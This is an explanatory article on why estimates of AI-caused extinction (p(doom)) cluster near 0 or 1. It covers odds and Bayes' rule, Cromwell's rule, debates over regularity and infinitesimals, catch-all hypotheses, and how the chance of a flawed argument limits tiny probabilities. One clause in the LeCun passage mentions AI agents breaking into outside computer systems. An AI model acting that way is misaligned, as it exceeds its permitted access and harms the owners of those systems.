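# Near-certain subjective probabilities in estimates of unprecedented AI outcomes

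## Subjective probability and why AI forecasts reach the extremes

A subjective probability, or credence, is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 she is certain that the claim is false, at 1 she is certain that it is true, and at 0.5 she thinks it equally likely to be true or false. Because the number measures belief rather than the frequency of past events, people can give one to something that has never happened, such as a war between two particular countries or the extinction of humanity by artificial intelligence. A person's credence in the latter is nicknamed p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and spread to newspapers in 2023.

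Probability estimates for unprecedented AI outcomes are often close to 0 or 1, or depend on a step whose probability is. An extreme probability is a credence below about 1% or above about 99%, including exactly 0 and 1. Percentages obscure how much these probabilities differ, and a different scale makes the differences clear.

### Odds, log-odds and Bayes' rule

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, or p/(1 − p). The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 10, a one-unit change in the log-odds is a tenfold change in the odds.

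| Credence | Odds (for : against) | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 : 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 1 : 99 | −2.0 |
| 0.1% | 1 : 999 | −3.0 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 : 999,999 | −6.0 |

Raising a probability from 0.0001% (one in a million) to 1% multiplies the odds by about 10,000, while raising it from 50% to 51% multiplies them by only 1.04, even though both changes are about one percentage point. The same is true near certainty, where 99% and 99.9999% have base-10 log-odds of about +2 and +6.

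Odds are the natural scale here because evidence acts on them by multiplication. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a credence in the light of evidence, is simplest in this form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a test for a hidden fault sets off an alarm in 80% of faulty machines and 4% of sound ones, a ratio of 20. An inspector who initially gives a machine a 1% chance of being faulty (odds of 1 to 99) hears the alarm and moves to odds of 20 to 99, or about 17%. A colleague who starts at one in a million moves to about 0.002% after the same alarm. If repeated alarms are independent, the inspector goes above 50% after the second alarm, and the colleague after the fifth.

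In log-odds, the multiplication becomes addition, and each alarm adds about 1.3. Probabilities of exactly 0 and exactly 1 are infinitely far out on that scale, so no finite number of alarms can move an estimate to either one or away from it. This is the reason for Cromwell's rule, the statistician Dennis Lindley's advice to assign 0 only to logical falsehoods and 1 only to logical truths.

Forecasts about AI also rely heavily on conditional probability, the credence in one claim on the supposition that another is true. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.2 that superintelligence, a system that outdoes people at every kind of task, will arrive this century, and 0.5 that humanity will go extinct if it does. Her credence that both will happen is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. Two people who share these views could seem to disagree if one quoted the 0.5 and the other the 0.1.

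### Outcomes with no record to count

Most everyday probabilities are based at least partly on counts of past events. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the examples of the chance of rain, which is based on physics and centuries of weather data, and the risk of dying in a plane crash, which is based on more than a hundred years of flights. Extinction by AI has no such baseline, because nobody would survive to record it.

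An unprecedented AI outcome has an observed frequency of zero, and it is unclear which trials that zero covers. Forecasters usually pick a reference class, a group of similar cases with a known record, and estimate the probability from that record. But one event belongs to many reference classes, and the estimate differs from class to class, which is known as the reference-class problem.

The same formula can give very different probabilities depending on what one chooses to count. Laplace's rule of succession gives an event that has not occurred in n trials a chance of 1/(n + 2) on the next trial. Human beings have survived for about 300,000 years, so if each year is a trial, the rule gives extinction a chance of roughly one in 300,000 in the coming year. AI research has gone about 70 years without killing everyone, counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, so the rule gives extinction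 by AI a chance of one in 72, or 1.4%, which is some 4,000 times higher. Together the results are absurd, because they make extinction by AI far more likely than extinction by any cause at all. Neither figure is suitable as a forecast.

People who argue about AI also choose reference classes, usually without calling them that. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compares keeping a superintelligence under control to building a perpetual motion machine. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he also likens it to writing "the most complex software ever on the first try with zero bugs" and then keeping it free of bugs for a century. Hardly any project in that class has succeeded. Shendruk's class is religious prophecies of the end of the world, all of which have failed so far. In another podcast interview, Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*,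 the host Geoff Nielson proposes nuclear weapons, which killed great numbers of people before governments stepped back and signed treaties. Yampolskiy rejects the comparison, arguing that a bomb is a tool somebody has to decide to use, while a superintelligent agent would make its own decisions.

That exchange partly explains why AI forecasts reach the extremes. Attempts to write bug-free software have almost always failed, and so have prophecies of doomsday, so anyone who adopts either reference class and trusts it will estimate a probability near 1 or near 0. The disagreement is then about which cases resemble the future, and counting more cases within either class will not settle it.

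The standard way to fix vague forecasts is that of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his studies of expert prediction, who ties each forecast to an objective measure, sets a deadline and waits. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that waiting is of little use when the forecast is that all humans will die. Harford sees more promise in forecasts of smaller AI disasters, measured in money or lives lost, because people can observe those and may learn something from them about the large ones. This assumes that small and large disasters have related causes.

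Shendruk concludes that p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign". She is right that it lacks the authority of a measurement, since nobody has measured anything and a forecaster's fame adds no data. But the number still expresses a credence, or degree of belief, and people act on credences. A legislator who votes for or against a ban on superintelligence acts on some view of the odds, whether or not she writes it down. An estimate deserves as much trust as the reasoning behind it, and an extreme estimate needs very good reasoning.

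### The spread of public estimates

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public post accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and wrote that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade".

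A year earlier, on 17 September 2025, an interviewer asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for his p(doom) on stage. He said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The quoted estimate has no deadline and does not mention extinction.

Sources report several estimates from Yampolskiy near the top of the scale. According to the encyclopedia entry *P(doom)*, he posted "I am at 99.999999%" on 12 March 2024. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) puts him at 99.99%, and IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026) puts him at 99.9% within the next century. The lowest and highest figures differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but by a factor of about 100,000 when expressed as odds.

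Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, is near the bottom of the range. The estimate usually attributed to him is below 0.01%, or less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity, but TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* reports it second-hand and not in his words. The percentage also doesn't match the asteroid comparison. An impact like the one that ended the dinosaurs happens perhaps once in 100 million years, or about a one-in-a-million chance per century, which is a hundred times less than 0.01%. LeCun's own wording is less precise. Scribner quotes him as calling any guess a wild one and doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Forlini (2026), who interviewed him for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In the article itself,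 the "zero concerns" of her headline refers to recent incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, not to extinction.

Other public figures say only that the probability is above zero. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, for example, told Fortune (2026), "It's not zero." That is consistent with any probability from one in a billion to near-certainty.

These figures are not all estimates of the same thing. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that definitions differ and that the time horizon is often missing. The horizon alone can move an estimate close to 0% or 100%. Marcus (2026) tells readers not to worry in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, but the claim covers the years to 2030, and a person could accept it and still be alarmed about 2100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating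 Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), a panel of language models put the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 0.01% within twelve months and 12.3% by 2100.

Time horizons and definitions also change when forecasts are repeated. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but changes it to "by 2030" a few lines later. If the risk is spread evenly over the ten years, a 10% chance within the decade is only a 4% to 5% chance by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute cites Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades, but he did not say that.

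### What an extreme number can mean

Even when the outcome and the date are fixed, a figure such as 0% or 99.9% may be a considered belief, a rounded number, or a modelling assumption made for convenience.

A credence is a considered belief if its holder has reasons for that number rather than one ten times nearer the middle. Yampolskiy offers some reasons for his. When Nielson asked whether 99.99% was missing a few nines, he answered "Keep adding nines", because he keeps meeting people who expect doom for reasons independent of his own. If the dangers really are independent and each leaves a one-in-ten chance of survival, each new danger does add a nine. Asked why he stops short of 100%, he said "I could be wrong", since one of his arguments might contain a mistake, and he allowed a tiny chance that people will content themselves with narrow AI tools. So he believes that doom is nearly certain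 and can say why, but his reasons don't establish the exact number of nines. Moving from 99.999999% to 99.9% because of evidence would require a likelihood ratio of about 100,000 against doom, and Yampolskiy reports no such evidence, so the later nines seem to be there for emphasis.

Rounding does little harm in the middle of the probability scale. Someone who says 10% and means anything from 5% to 15% leaves the odds uncertain by a factor of a little over three, but 0% to the nearest whole per cent could mean one in 250, one in a billion or any smaller probability. *P(doom)* lists the investor Marc Andreessen at 0% and the software engineer Grady Booch at about 0%. Booch says doom is as likely as all the oxygen in his room moving to one corner and suffocating him. Taken literally, that probability has more zeros after the decimal point than anyone could write out. More plausibly, Booch meant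 that the risk is so small that he ignores it, which he could do with a wide range of credences.

Some stated probabilities don't reflect the speaker's beliefs, even roughly. Harford notes that people make predictions as small talk, to attract attention or to build a reputation. The entry's list includes one p(doom) of minus 50%, which cannot be a probability. Middling numbers need the same caution. According to Axios, an estimate of 10% inside a laboratory "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty". Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own range is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such estimates is "really just making a wild guess".

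A forecaster may set a claim's probability to 1 or 0 as a modelling assumption, to make the rest of the problem manageable, without believing that value. Forecasters sometimes do this without saying so. Amodei paired his 25% with a 75% chance that things go "really, really well", and since the two add up to 100%, a merely mixed future gets a probability of zero. He was sorting the future into two categories and can hardly have meant to rule out a mixed one. The same thing can happen when someone drops the condition from a conditional claim. Yampolskiy told Fridman that he sees no good long-term outcome for humanity *if* people create general superintelligence. Fridman's introduction to the episode omits the "if" and describes him as arguing for an almost 100% chance that such AI will eventually destroy civilisation. For the forecaster who gave superintelligence a 0.2 chance of arriving and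 extinction a 0.5 chance if it does, dropping the "if" amounts to replacing the 0.2 with a 1, which raises her estimate from 10% to 50% even though her views haven't changed.

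## Cromwell's rule and why a probability of zero or one cannot be revised

On 3 August 1650 Oliver Cromwell, camped with his army outside Edinburgh, wrote to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland. The Scots were backing Charles II, whose father the English had executed the year before, and the leaders of the Church believed they were acting on the word of God. Cromwell asked them to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". They refused, and a month later he beat the Scottish army at Dunbar.

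Dennis Lindley's rule reserves probabilities of 0 and 1 for matters of logic. It takes its name from Cromwell's appeal, as Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* explains. In a passage reproduced in Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule*, Lindley writes that someone who treats "this cannot be true" as a probability of zero "will never be influenced by any data, which is surely absurd". He therefore advises people to "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese". One in a million is enough, but if the probability is zero, even an army of astronauts returning with cheese could not change it.

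### What Bayes' rule does to a zero

In terms of odds the derivation takes one line, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. Bayes' rule in terms of probabilities makes it easier to see where the evidence drops out:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)]

Here H is a hypothesis, E is the evidence and the vertical bar means "given". P(H) is the prior, the credence someone holds before seeing the evidence. If the prior is 0, the numerator is 0, so the result is 0. If the prior is 1, then P(not-H) is 0, the second term in the denominator disappears, and the fraction is P(E | H) divided by itself, which is 1. In both cases the credence stays the same however strong the evidence is.

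Evidence can raise a tiny prior, unlike a prior of zero. The table extends the earlier example of independent alarms, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, to much smaller priors.

| Prior credence | Pieces needed to pass 50% | Credence at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 80% |
| One in a million | 5 | 76% |
| One in a billion | 7 | 56% |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 24 | 94% |
| 0 | No number is enough | 0% |

One in a billion is ten million times smaller than 1%, yet five more pieces of evidence are enough to offset that difference. The pieces must be independent, so seven newspapers repeating one witness count as one piece of evidence.

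A probability of zero also distorts the probabilities a person gives to related claims. Suppose a woman gives a probability of exactly 0 to the theory that the Moon is made of green cheese, and a one-in-a-million chance that a crew of astronauts would fake its samples. The crew returns with cheese. Because she has ruled out a cheese Moon, she becomes certain of fraud. Her neighbour, who had given the cheese theory one chance in a billion, is 99.9% sure of fraud. Then a rival country's crew, just as unlikely to cheat and with no link to the first, also brings back cheese. Two independent frauds had a prior probability of one in a trillion, so the neighbour is now 99.9% sure that the Moon is made of cheese. The woman is certain that both crews cheated, and if a third crew brought back cheese, she would be certain that it had cheated too.

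If she had ruled out fraud as well, she would have given the cheese zero probability, and Bayes' rule would return 0/0, which is undefined. Alan Hájek, a philosopher at the Australian National University, regards this as a defect in the usual definition of conditional probability, which divides by the probability of the condition. In *Staying Regular?*, he prefers theories in the style of Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi that take conditional probabilities as basic. On those theories, a person can update on something she had given zero probability, provided she already has a view about what to believe if it happens. So, strictly, the rule that a zero cannot be revised holds only for evidence that the person thought had some chance of turning up. Nearly all real evidence is of that kind, because a hoax, a coincidence or a faulty instrument could nearly always explain it.

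### Free insurance and permanent disagreement

Regularity is the philosophical term for the requirement that every possible proposition get a credence above zero. David Lewis defended it on much the same grounds as Lindley. In a passage quoted in Greco's *Humility and Complexity* (2025), Lewis wrote that someone who starts without it would "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions" whatever the evidence. He applied the requirement only to a person's initial credences, before any learning. Greco doubts that it can be limited to those, since a person can also become certain of something false later.

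A separate argument concerns betting. Suppose that someone with a credence of p in a claim is willing to buy or sell, for £p, a bet that pays £1 if the claim is true. If her credences break the ordinary laws of probability, a bookmaker can make a set of bets with her, called a Dutch book, that together lose her money whatever happens. In 1955 John Kemeny and Abner Shimony independently showed that a credence of zero in something possible exposes her to a weaker kind of Dutch book, in which she might lose money and cannot gain any. Shimony called freedom from such bets coherence and Kemeny called it strict fairness, according to *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968). It is now called strict coherence.

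An insurer who gives a flood a probability of exactly zero should be willing to insure against it for nothing. She would then pay out if the flood came and earn nothing if it didn't, so refusing to issue the policy is never worse for her, and is better if the flood comes.

*The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) extends this to zero probabilities that are implied but not stated. The paper's example uses rain and heat, but the same argument applies to AI. A forecaster might give a 50% chance that superintelligence will arrive this century and a 50% chance that it will arrive and cause human extinction. These numbers imply a zero probability that it arrives and people survive. They also make £5 a fair price for a bet that pays £10 if superintelligence arrives, and for a bet that pays £10 if it arrives and causes extinction. She should therefore be willing to sell the first bet and buy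 the second. She would then lose £10 if superintelligence arrived and people survived, and break even in every other case, assuming the bets could be settled after an extinction.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* raises the question of whether it is so bad to be open to bets like these. The argument is indeed weaker than the ordinary Dutch book. It will not convert someone who is certain that there will be no flood, because she sees no danger in giving away flood insurance. But it does show that she gains nothing by setting the probability at zero. With a credence of one in a billion, she would charge a fraction of a penny for the policy and otherwise live exactly as before. In forecasting, the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for a zero if the event happens.

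Probabilities of zero also prevent people from coming to agree. Suppose a stranger has three coins, two fair and one with heads on both sides. He picks one out of sight and tosses it repeatedly, and it lands heads every time. Anna assumes he picked at random, so she starts with a credence of one in three that it is the trick coin, and after three heads she is at 80%. Carla trusts the stranger and starts at one in a million. Ben trusts him completely and starts at zero. After thirty heads, Anna and Carla are both above 99.9%, although Anna's initial odds were 500,000 times higher than Carla's. Ben is still at zero and believes that a fair coin landed heads thirty times in a row, which has a probability of about one in a billion.

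All three agree about how strongly each toss favours the trick coin, so explaining the evidence to Ben again would not help. According to several theorems in Bayesian statistics, people who see enough of the same data end up with similar opinions, but Hájek points out that various such results depend on regularity.

### Evidence that may itself be wrong

If Anna reads the thirty-first toss as tails, her credence in the trick coin falls to exactly zero, since that coin has no tails side. If she misread the toss in poor light, she now has the same problem Ben had, and no later run of heads will raise her credence above zero.

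Her zero comes from conditioning, the standard way of learning from evidence. When a person learns some evidence E, her new credence in each hypothesis is her old credence in it given E. Since the probability of E given E is 1, she becomes certain of E and gives its denial a probability of zero. This is an awkward objection to regularity, the principle that only impossibilities should get a probability of zero, because conditioning violates it whenever someone learns this way.

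Richard Jeffrey's rule avoids this. It applies when an experience changes someone's credence in E to some number e, which may be less than 1:

new P(H) = P(H | E) × e + P(H | not-E) × (1 − e)

In Jeffrey's example, a gambler thinks a racehorse called Mudrunner runs best on mud. Suppose she gives the horse a 60% chance on a muddy course and 10% on a dry one, and thinks mud is 30% likely, which makes its overall chance 25%. She then sees a very cloudy sky and raises her credence in mud to 80%. The horse's chance is now 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 50%, though she has not become certain of anything. When e equals 1, Jeffrey's rule is the same as ordinary conditioning. The rule would also help Anna. If her glimpse of the coin leaves her only 99% sure of tails, she keeps a credence of about 1% in the trick coin, and seven more heads raise that credence back above 50%.

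Jeffrey's rule has its own difficulty, which Jonathan Weisberg illustrated with a jelly bean. A woman sees a bean that looks red and becomes more confident that it is red. If she then learns that the lighting is deceptive, her confidence should drop. But before she looked, she treated the lighting and the bean's colour as independent. Jeffrey's rule leaves her credences conditional on the colour unchanged, so the two remain independent and learning about the lighting does not lower her confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a more flexible rule by Konek as one reply. She can also include "the lighting is deceptive" among the possibilities whose probabilities the experience directly changes, but only if she has thought of it beforehand.

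Jeffrey's rule prevents new zeros but does not change existing ones, so it would not help Ben. If P(H) is 0, then P(H | E) and P(H | not-E) are both 0, and their weighted sum is 0 for every value of e.

### Infinitely many possibilities

The best-known objections to regularity involve infinity. Suppose someone throws an infinitely thin dart at the line from 0 to 1, and the dart is equally likely to hit any point. If each point had the same positive probability, however small, the probabilities of enough points would add up to more than 1. So each point must have a probability of zero, even though the dart will hit one of them.

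Almost every point on a line must have probability zero, even if the points are not equally likely. At most ten points can have a probability of a tenth or more, at most a hundred can have a hundredth or more, and so on. Going through these groups in order gives a list of every point with a positive probability, but Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain all the points on a line.

Even a hypothesis people care about can get a probability of zero. Someone who knows nothing about a coin might spread her credence evenly over every possible bias from 0 to 1. The probability that the bias lies between 0.4 and 0.6 is then 0.2, but the probability that it is exactly 0.5, meaning the coin is fair, is 0. Her opinions don't seem irrational, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry observes. But no amount of tossing can ever persuade her that the coin is exactly fair. If that hypothesis matters to her,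 she can assign it some credence of its own, say 50%, and spread only the rest over the possible biases. Then 500 heads in 1,000 tosses would raise her credence that the coin is fair to about 96%.

Lewis's more general reply was to allow infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. The hyperreals are a well-behaved number system that includes infinitesimals, and with them every point on the dart's line can have a positive probability.

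Timothy Williamson (2007) argued in *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?* that infinitesimals do not save regularity either. He imagines a fair coin tossed once a second forever. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads. This requires the first toss to land heads, which has a probability of ½, and all the later tosses to land heads too. But the later tosses are also an endless series of fair coin tosses, starting one second later, so the probability that they all land heads should also be x. Then x = x/2, so x must be 0, even if infinitesimals are allowed.

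The disputed step assigns both series the same probability. Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, argues that Williamson's proof is mistaken and that a corrected version instead refutes the assumption that starting the series later leaves its probability unchanged. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018), in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, also defend a theory that combines infinitesimals with regularity. On such a theory, two physically identical processes can differ in probability because one begins a second after the other. According to *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities*, moving or rotating certain sets of outcomes can also change their probability, so physical laws that are the same everywhere in space and time could not fix such probabilities. The differences are infinitesimal, and no experiment could detect them.

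Pruss (2012), in *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity*, argues from the sizes of infinite sets that whatever number system one uses for probabilities, some collection of possibilities is so large that some of them must get zero. Hájek describes the debate as an arms race in which one side adds numbers and the other adds possibilities. By Pruss's result, the side adding possibilities can always add enough to force a zero. Easwaran, in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, thinks the race was a mistake, because two claims can both have a credence of zero and still differ in the rest of a person's opinions. For instance, someone can judge "the coin is exactly fair" to be more probable than "the coin is both fair and not fair" while giving both a credence of zero.

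Regularity, then, probably fails as a law about every conceivable proposition, but that does not justify giving zero to an ordinary forecast. In *On two arguments for Bayesian regularity*, Pruss (2021) notes that the difficulty of conditioning on zero-probability events is no reason to avoid zeros for events on which one would never condition. A dart landing on one exact real number is such an event, because every measurement has a margin of error and so nobody will ever observe it. In *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, Pruss (2021) adds that endless coin tosses and infinitely fine spinners do not come up in scientific practice, and that for the awkward cases that do, one can choose ordinary probabilities that are regular enough. The question of whether an AI system will cause a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 has only two possible answers,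 so a forecaster can easily give both a positive probability.

### Hájek's wider case

Hájek also asks what "possible" means in the claim that everything possible deserves a positive credence. If it means logically possible, the principle is too strong, because "Clinton is the number 17" contains no formal contradiction, yet a reasonable person can give it zero. If it means true in some possible world, the principle covers the proposition that no thinking thing exists, which anyone who considers it can see is false. The most plausible version covers only live possibilities, meaning those the person isn't certain are false. Hájek thinks the dart example defeats even this version.

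Hájek adds that people may reasonably assign no probability, not even zero, to some live possibilities. For example, several philosophers hold that someone deciding what to do cannot at the same time assign probabilities to her own choice. Hájek concedes that such examples are controversial. In any case, a missing probability is less harmful than a zero because a person can supply it later.

His most practical objection comes from decision theory, in which the value of each outcome is weighted by its probability. There are coherent stories in which an act leads to an infinitely good result. If each story must have some positive probability, then every act has an infinite or undefined expected value, and the theory can't be used to choose between acts. Greco summarises this argument without endorsing it. The usual reply is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be, which treats the infinite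 values as the source of the problem and doesn't change the credences.

Probabilities of zero also cause trouble for decisions, as Hájek stresses. A free ticket that pays a million dollars if the dart lands exactly on ½ has an expected value of zero, the same as having no ticket, although its holder might win and cannot lose. Hájek concludes that the standard theory needs replacing, not that people should feel free to use zeros.

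### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

Cromwell's rule is easy to follow only for hypotheses that someone has named. A physicist in 1850 could not have assigned general relativity a probability of one in a thousand, because nobody had thought of it. If her credences in the theories she knew added up to 1, she had implicitly given it a probability of zero.

The obvious remedy is to keep some credence for "something else". Shimony called this the catch-all hypothesis, the claim that every hypothesis on the list is false. The history of science suggests that the credence it gets should often be large. Pierre Duhem pointed out that physicists had treated light as either a swarm of particles or a wave in some medium, as if it could not be anything else, and quantum theory later gave an answer that was neither. Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, argues that scientists have repeatedly settled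 on a theory by eliminating its rivals when a serious alternative was missing from the list. He infers that today's scientists are probably doing the same with their most fundamental theories. Elimination can still work when an alternative is missing, as long as some of the credence taken from a refuted theory goes to the catch-all.

Arguments about AI often work by elimination. Some people conclude that AI is safe because every known danger has a remedy, and others that disaster is certain because every known safeguard has failed. Both groups assign zero probability to the catch-all, which covers the possibilities they haven't listed. Anyone who lists three ways AI could cause a catastrophe and treats the sum of their probabilities as the probability of catastrophe does the same.

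The catch-all is hard to use, however, because applying Bayes' rule requires an estimate of how probable the evidence would be if the catch-all were true. Suppose someone gives theory A 60%, theory B 39% and the catch-all 1%, then observes something that had a one in 10,000 chance under either theory. If she guesses that the observation had a one in 1,000 chance under the catch-all, the catch-all's probability rises to 9%. A guess of one in 100 raises it to 50%, and a guess of one in ten raises it to 91%. The catch-all makes no predictions, so she can't use it to work out which guess is right. Even a poor guess is an improvement, though, because without a catch-all she would still give about 61% and 39% to two theories that had both just failed badly.

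Shimony suggested a way to avoid assigning a probability to the truth being missing from a person's list of theories. She can treat all her credences as conditional on the truth being somewhere on the list. If the list contains only theories A and B, and she thinks B is twice as likely as A, she gives A one third. When somebody proposes a theory C that seems as likely as A, the ratio becomes 1:2:1 and A falls to a quarter, even though she never anticipated C. But someone who has to act wants to know how likely A is, not only how likely it is if her list is complete. Some decision theorists reply that people always act on simplified pictures of their situation. That is true, so she should state the completeness of her list as one of her assumptions.

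Greco goes further and rejects regularity as a model of open-mindedness for human beings, because there are far too many coherent hypotheses for anyone to assign a credence to each. A poker player thinks about the 52 cards in a deck and not about the chance that her opponent is holding an "earl of quills", so she has in effect given it zero. Adding a catch-all for strange cards would still leave out the possibility that her opponent loses the hand and shoots her. Greco advises reasoning within a small model and being willing to discard it when something happens that it doesn't cover, though he admits that nobody has a good account of when to do so. Still, his view explains how a sensible person can use zeros every day. A zero in a working model does little harm as long as she remembers that she put it there for convenience, but treating it as a discovery does a great deal of harm.

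### How small is too small

Cromwell's rule excludes a credence of zero but sets no minimum above it, so even 10⁻³⁰ is allowed. Lindley's figure of one in a million for the probability that the moon is made of green cheese was only an example.

No finite amount of evidence can raise a probability of 0, but in principle 24 independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, would raise a probability of 10⁻³⁰ above even odds. In practice there may never be 24. Stronger evidence is hard to find, because the reliability of a source limits the likelihood ratio it can provide. If an instrument gives a false alarm once in a million trials, its alarm has a likelihood ratio of at most a million, and it would take alarms from at least five such instruments, with no shared faults, to bring a credence of 10⁻³⁰ up to even odds. For anyone with less evidence than that, a credence of 10⁻³⁰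 satisfies Cromwell's rule but has nearly the same practical effect as a credence of 0.

Marc Andreessen's 0% for AI doom breaks the rule if he means it literally. Grady Booch compared the probability to that of all the oxygen in a room moving to one corner, which does not break the rule because it is above zero. It is so small, though, that no evidence anyone is likely to collect would change it much. Anyone who objects to Booch's estimate needs a reason to think it is too small, such as the chance that the argument behind it contains a mistake.

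## How the chance of a mistaken argument limits a tiny probability

Suppose an official reads a safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's authors may have made a mistake that nobody noticed, and the chance of that is probably far greater than one in a billion. For this reason, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that she should not adopt the figure as her own credence. It is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and she has to allow for the possibility that it isn't:

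P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound. Suppose the official thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The first term is then about 10⁻⁹ and the second is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The second term accounts for 99.9% of it.

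With those two guesses fixed, a smaller calculated probability soon stops making any difference:

| Calculated probability | Probability allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1.001 in a million |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in a million |
| 0 | 1 in a million |

The estimate can't be lower than the second term. The last row applies this to claims that a disaster is impossible, since those may also be mistaken.

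When an argument gives a tiny probability for a risk, allowing for a flaw in the argument almost always raises the estimate, because the risk would probably be higher if the argument were wrong. For the same reason, allowing for a flaw almost always lowers an estimate near certainty. Yampolskiy's 99.999999% probability of doom leaves humanity a one-in-100-million chance of survival. If he allowed a 1% chance that his reasoning is flawed, and a one-in-ten chance of survival in that case, the probability of survival would be at least 0.1%. His probability of doom could then be no higher than 99.9%, the lowest of the figures attributed to him.

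Ord and colleagues apply the same test to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the official should take the report at face value, her estimate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory (T), the model that applies the theory to the case at hand (M), and the calculation (C). The argument is sound if the theory and model are adequate for the purpose and the calculation is correct:

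P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

An adequate theory needn't be exactly true. Newton's mechanics is good enough for many purposes, though not for working out the orbitals of electrons.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because his theory was flawed. He calculated from the flow of heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was producing heat inside it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test were experts in a hard science who knew that the stakes were high. Their theory was good, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb yielded 15, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

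Calculation errors can be simple mistakes. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. Errors can also stay hidden until conditions are extreme, which is worrying in a study of extreme events. A bug in a search routine in Java's standard libraries went unnoticed for nine years because it only appeared with very large lists.

### How often published work is wrong

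Few people have measured error rates in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues use evidence from related fields. Hospitals give roughly 1% to 2% of drugs at the wrong dose, even though staff have strong reasons to get the arithmetic right. Risk analysts have more time to check their work, but Ord and colleagues doubt that analysts are many orders of magnitude more reliable, and suggest a one-in-1,000 chance of a mistake per simple calculation. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

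Retractions are rarer. Journals had retracted about six in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but Cokol and colleagues estimated in 2007 that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Most retractions are for honest error, though some are for fraud. The rate of serious flaws should be higher than the retraction rate, because a paper can be wrong without anyone noticing or retracting it.

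An audit described in Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* found that about one in 277 biomedical papers published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. A fabricated reference suggests that nobody checked the paper carefully, though its conclusion may still be true.

Mathematical arguments can also be mistaken. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them, about one in 240, over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair a proof and one only to correct a citation. One in 240 is a lower bound on the error rate, since it reflects only one day of scrutiny, and Alex Townsend, a mathematician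 at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspects more errors will turn up.

A particular argument may be far better or worse than average, so none of this determines the chance that it is flawed. But anyone who puts that chance below one in 1,000 needs a specific reason to think the argument is unusually reliable.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

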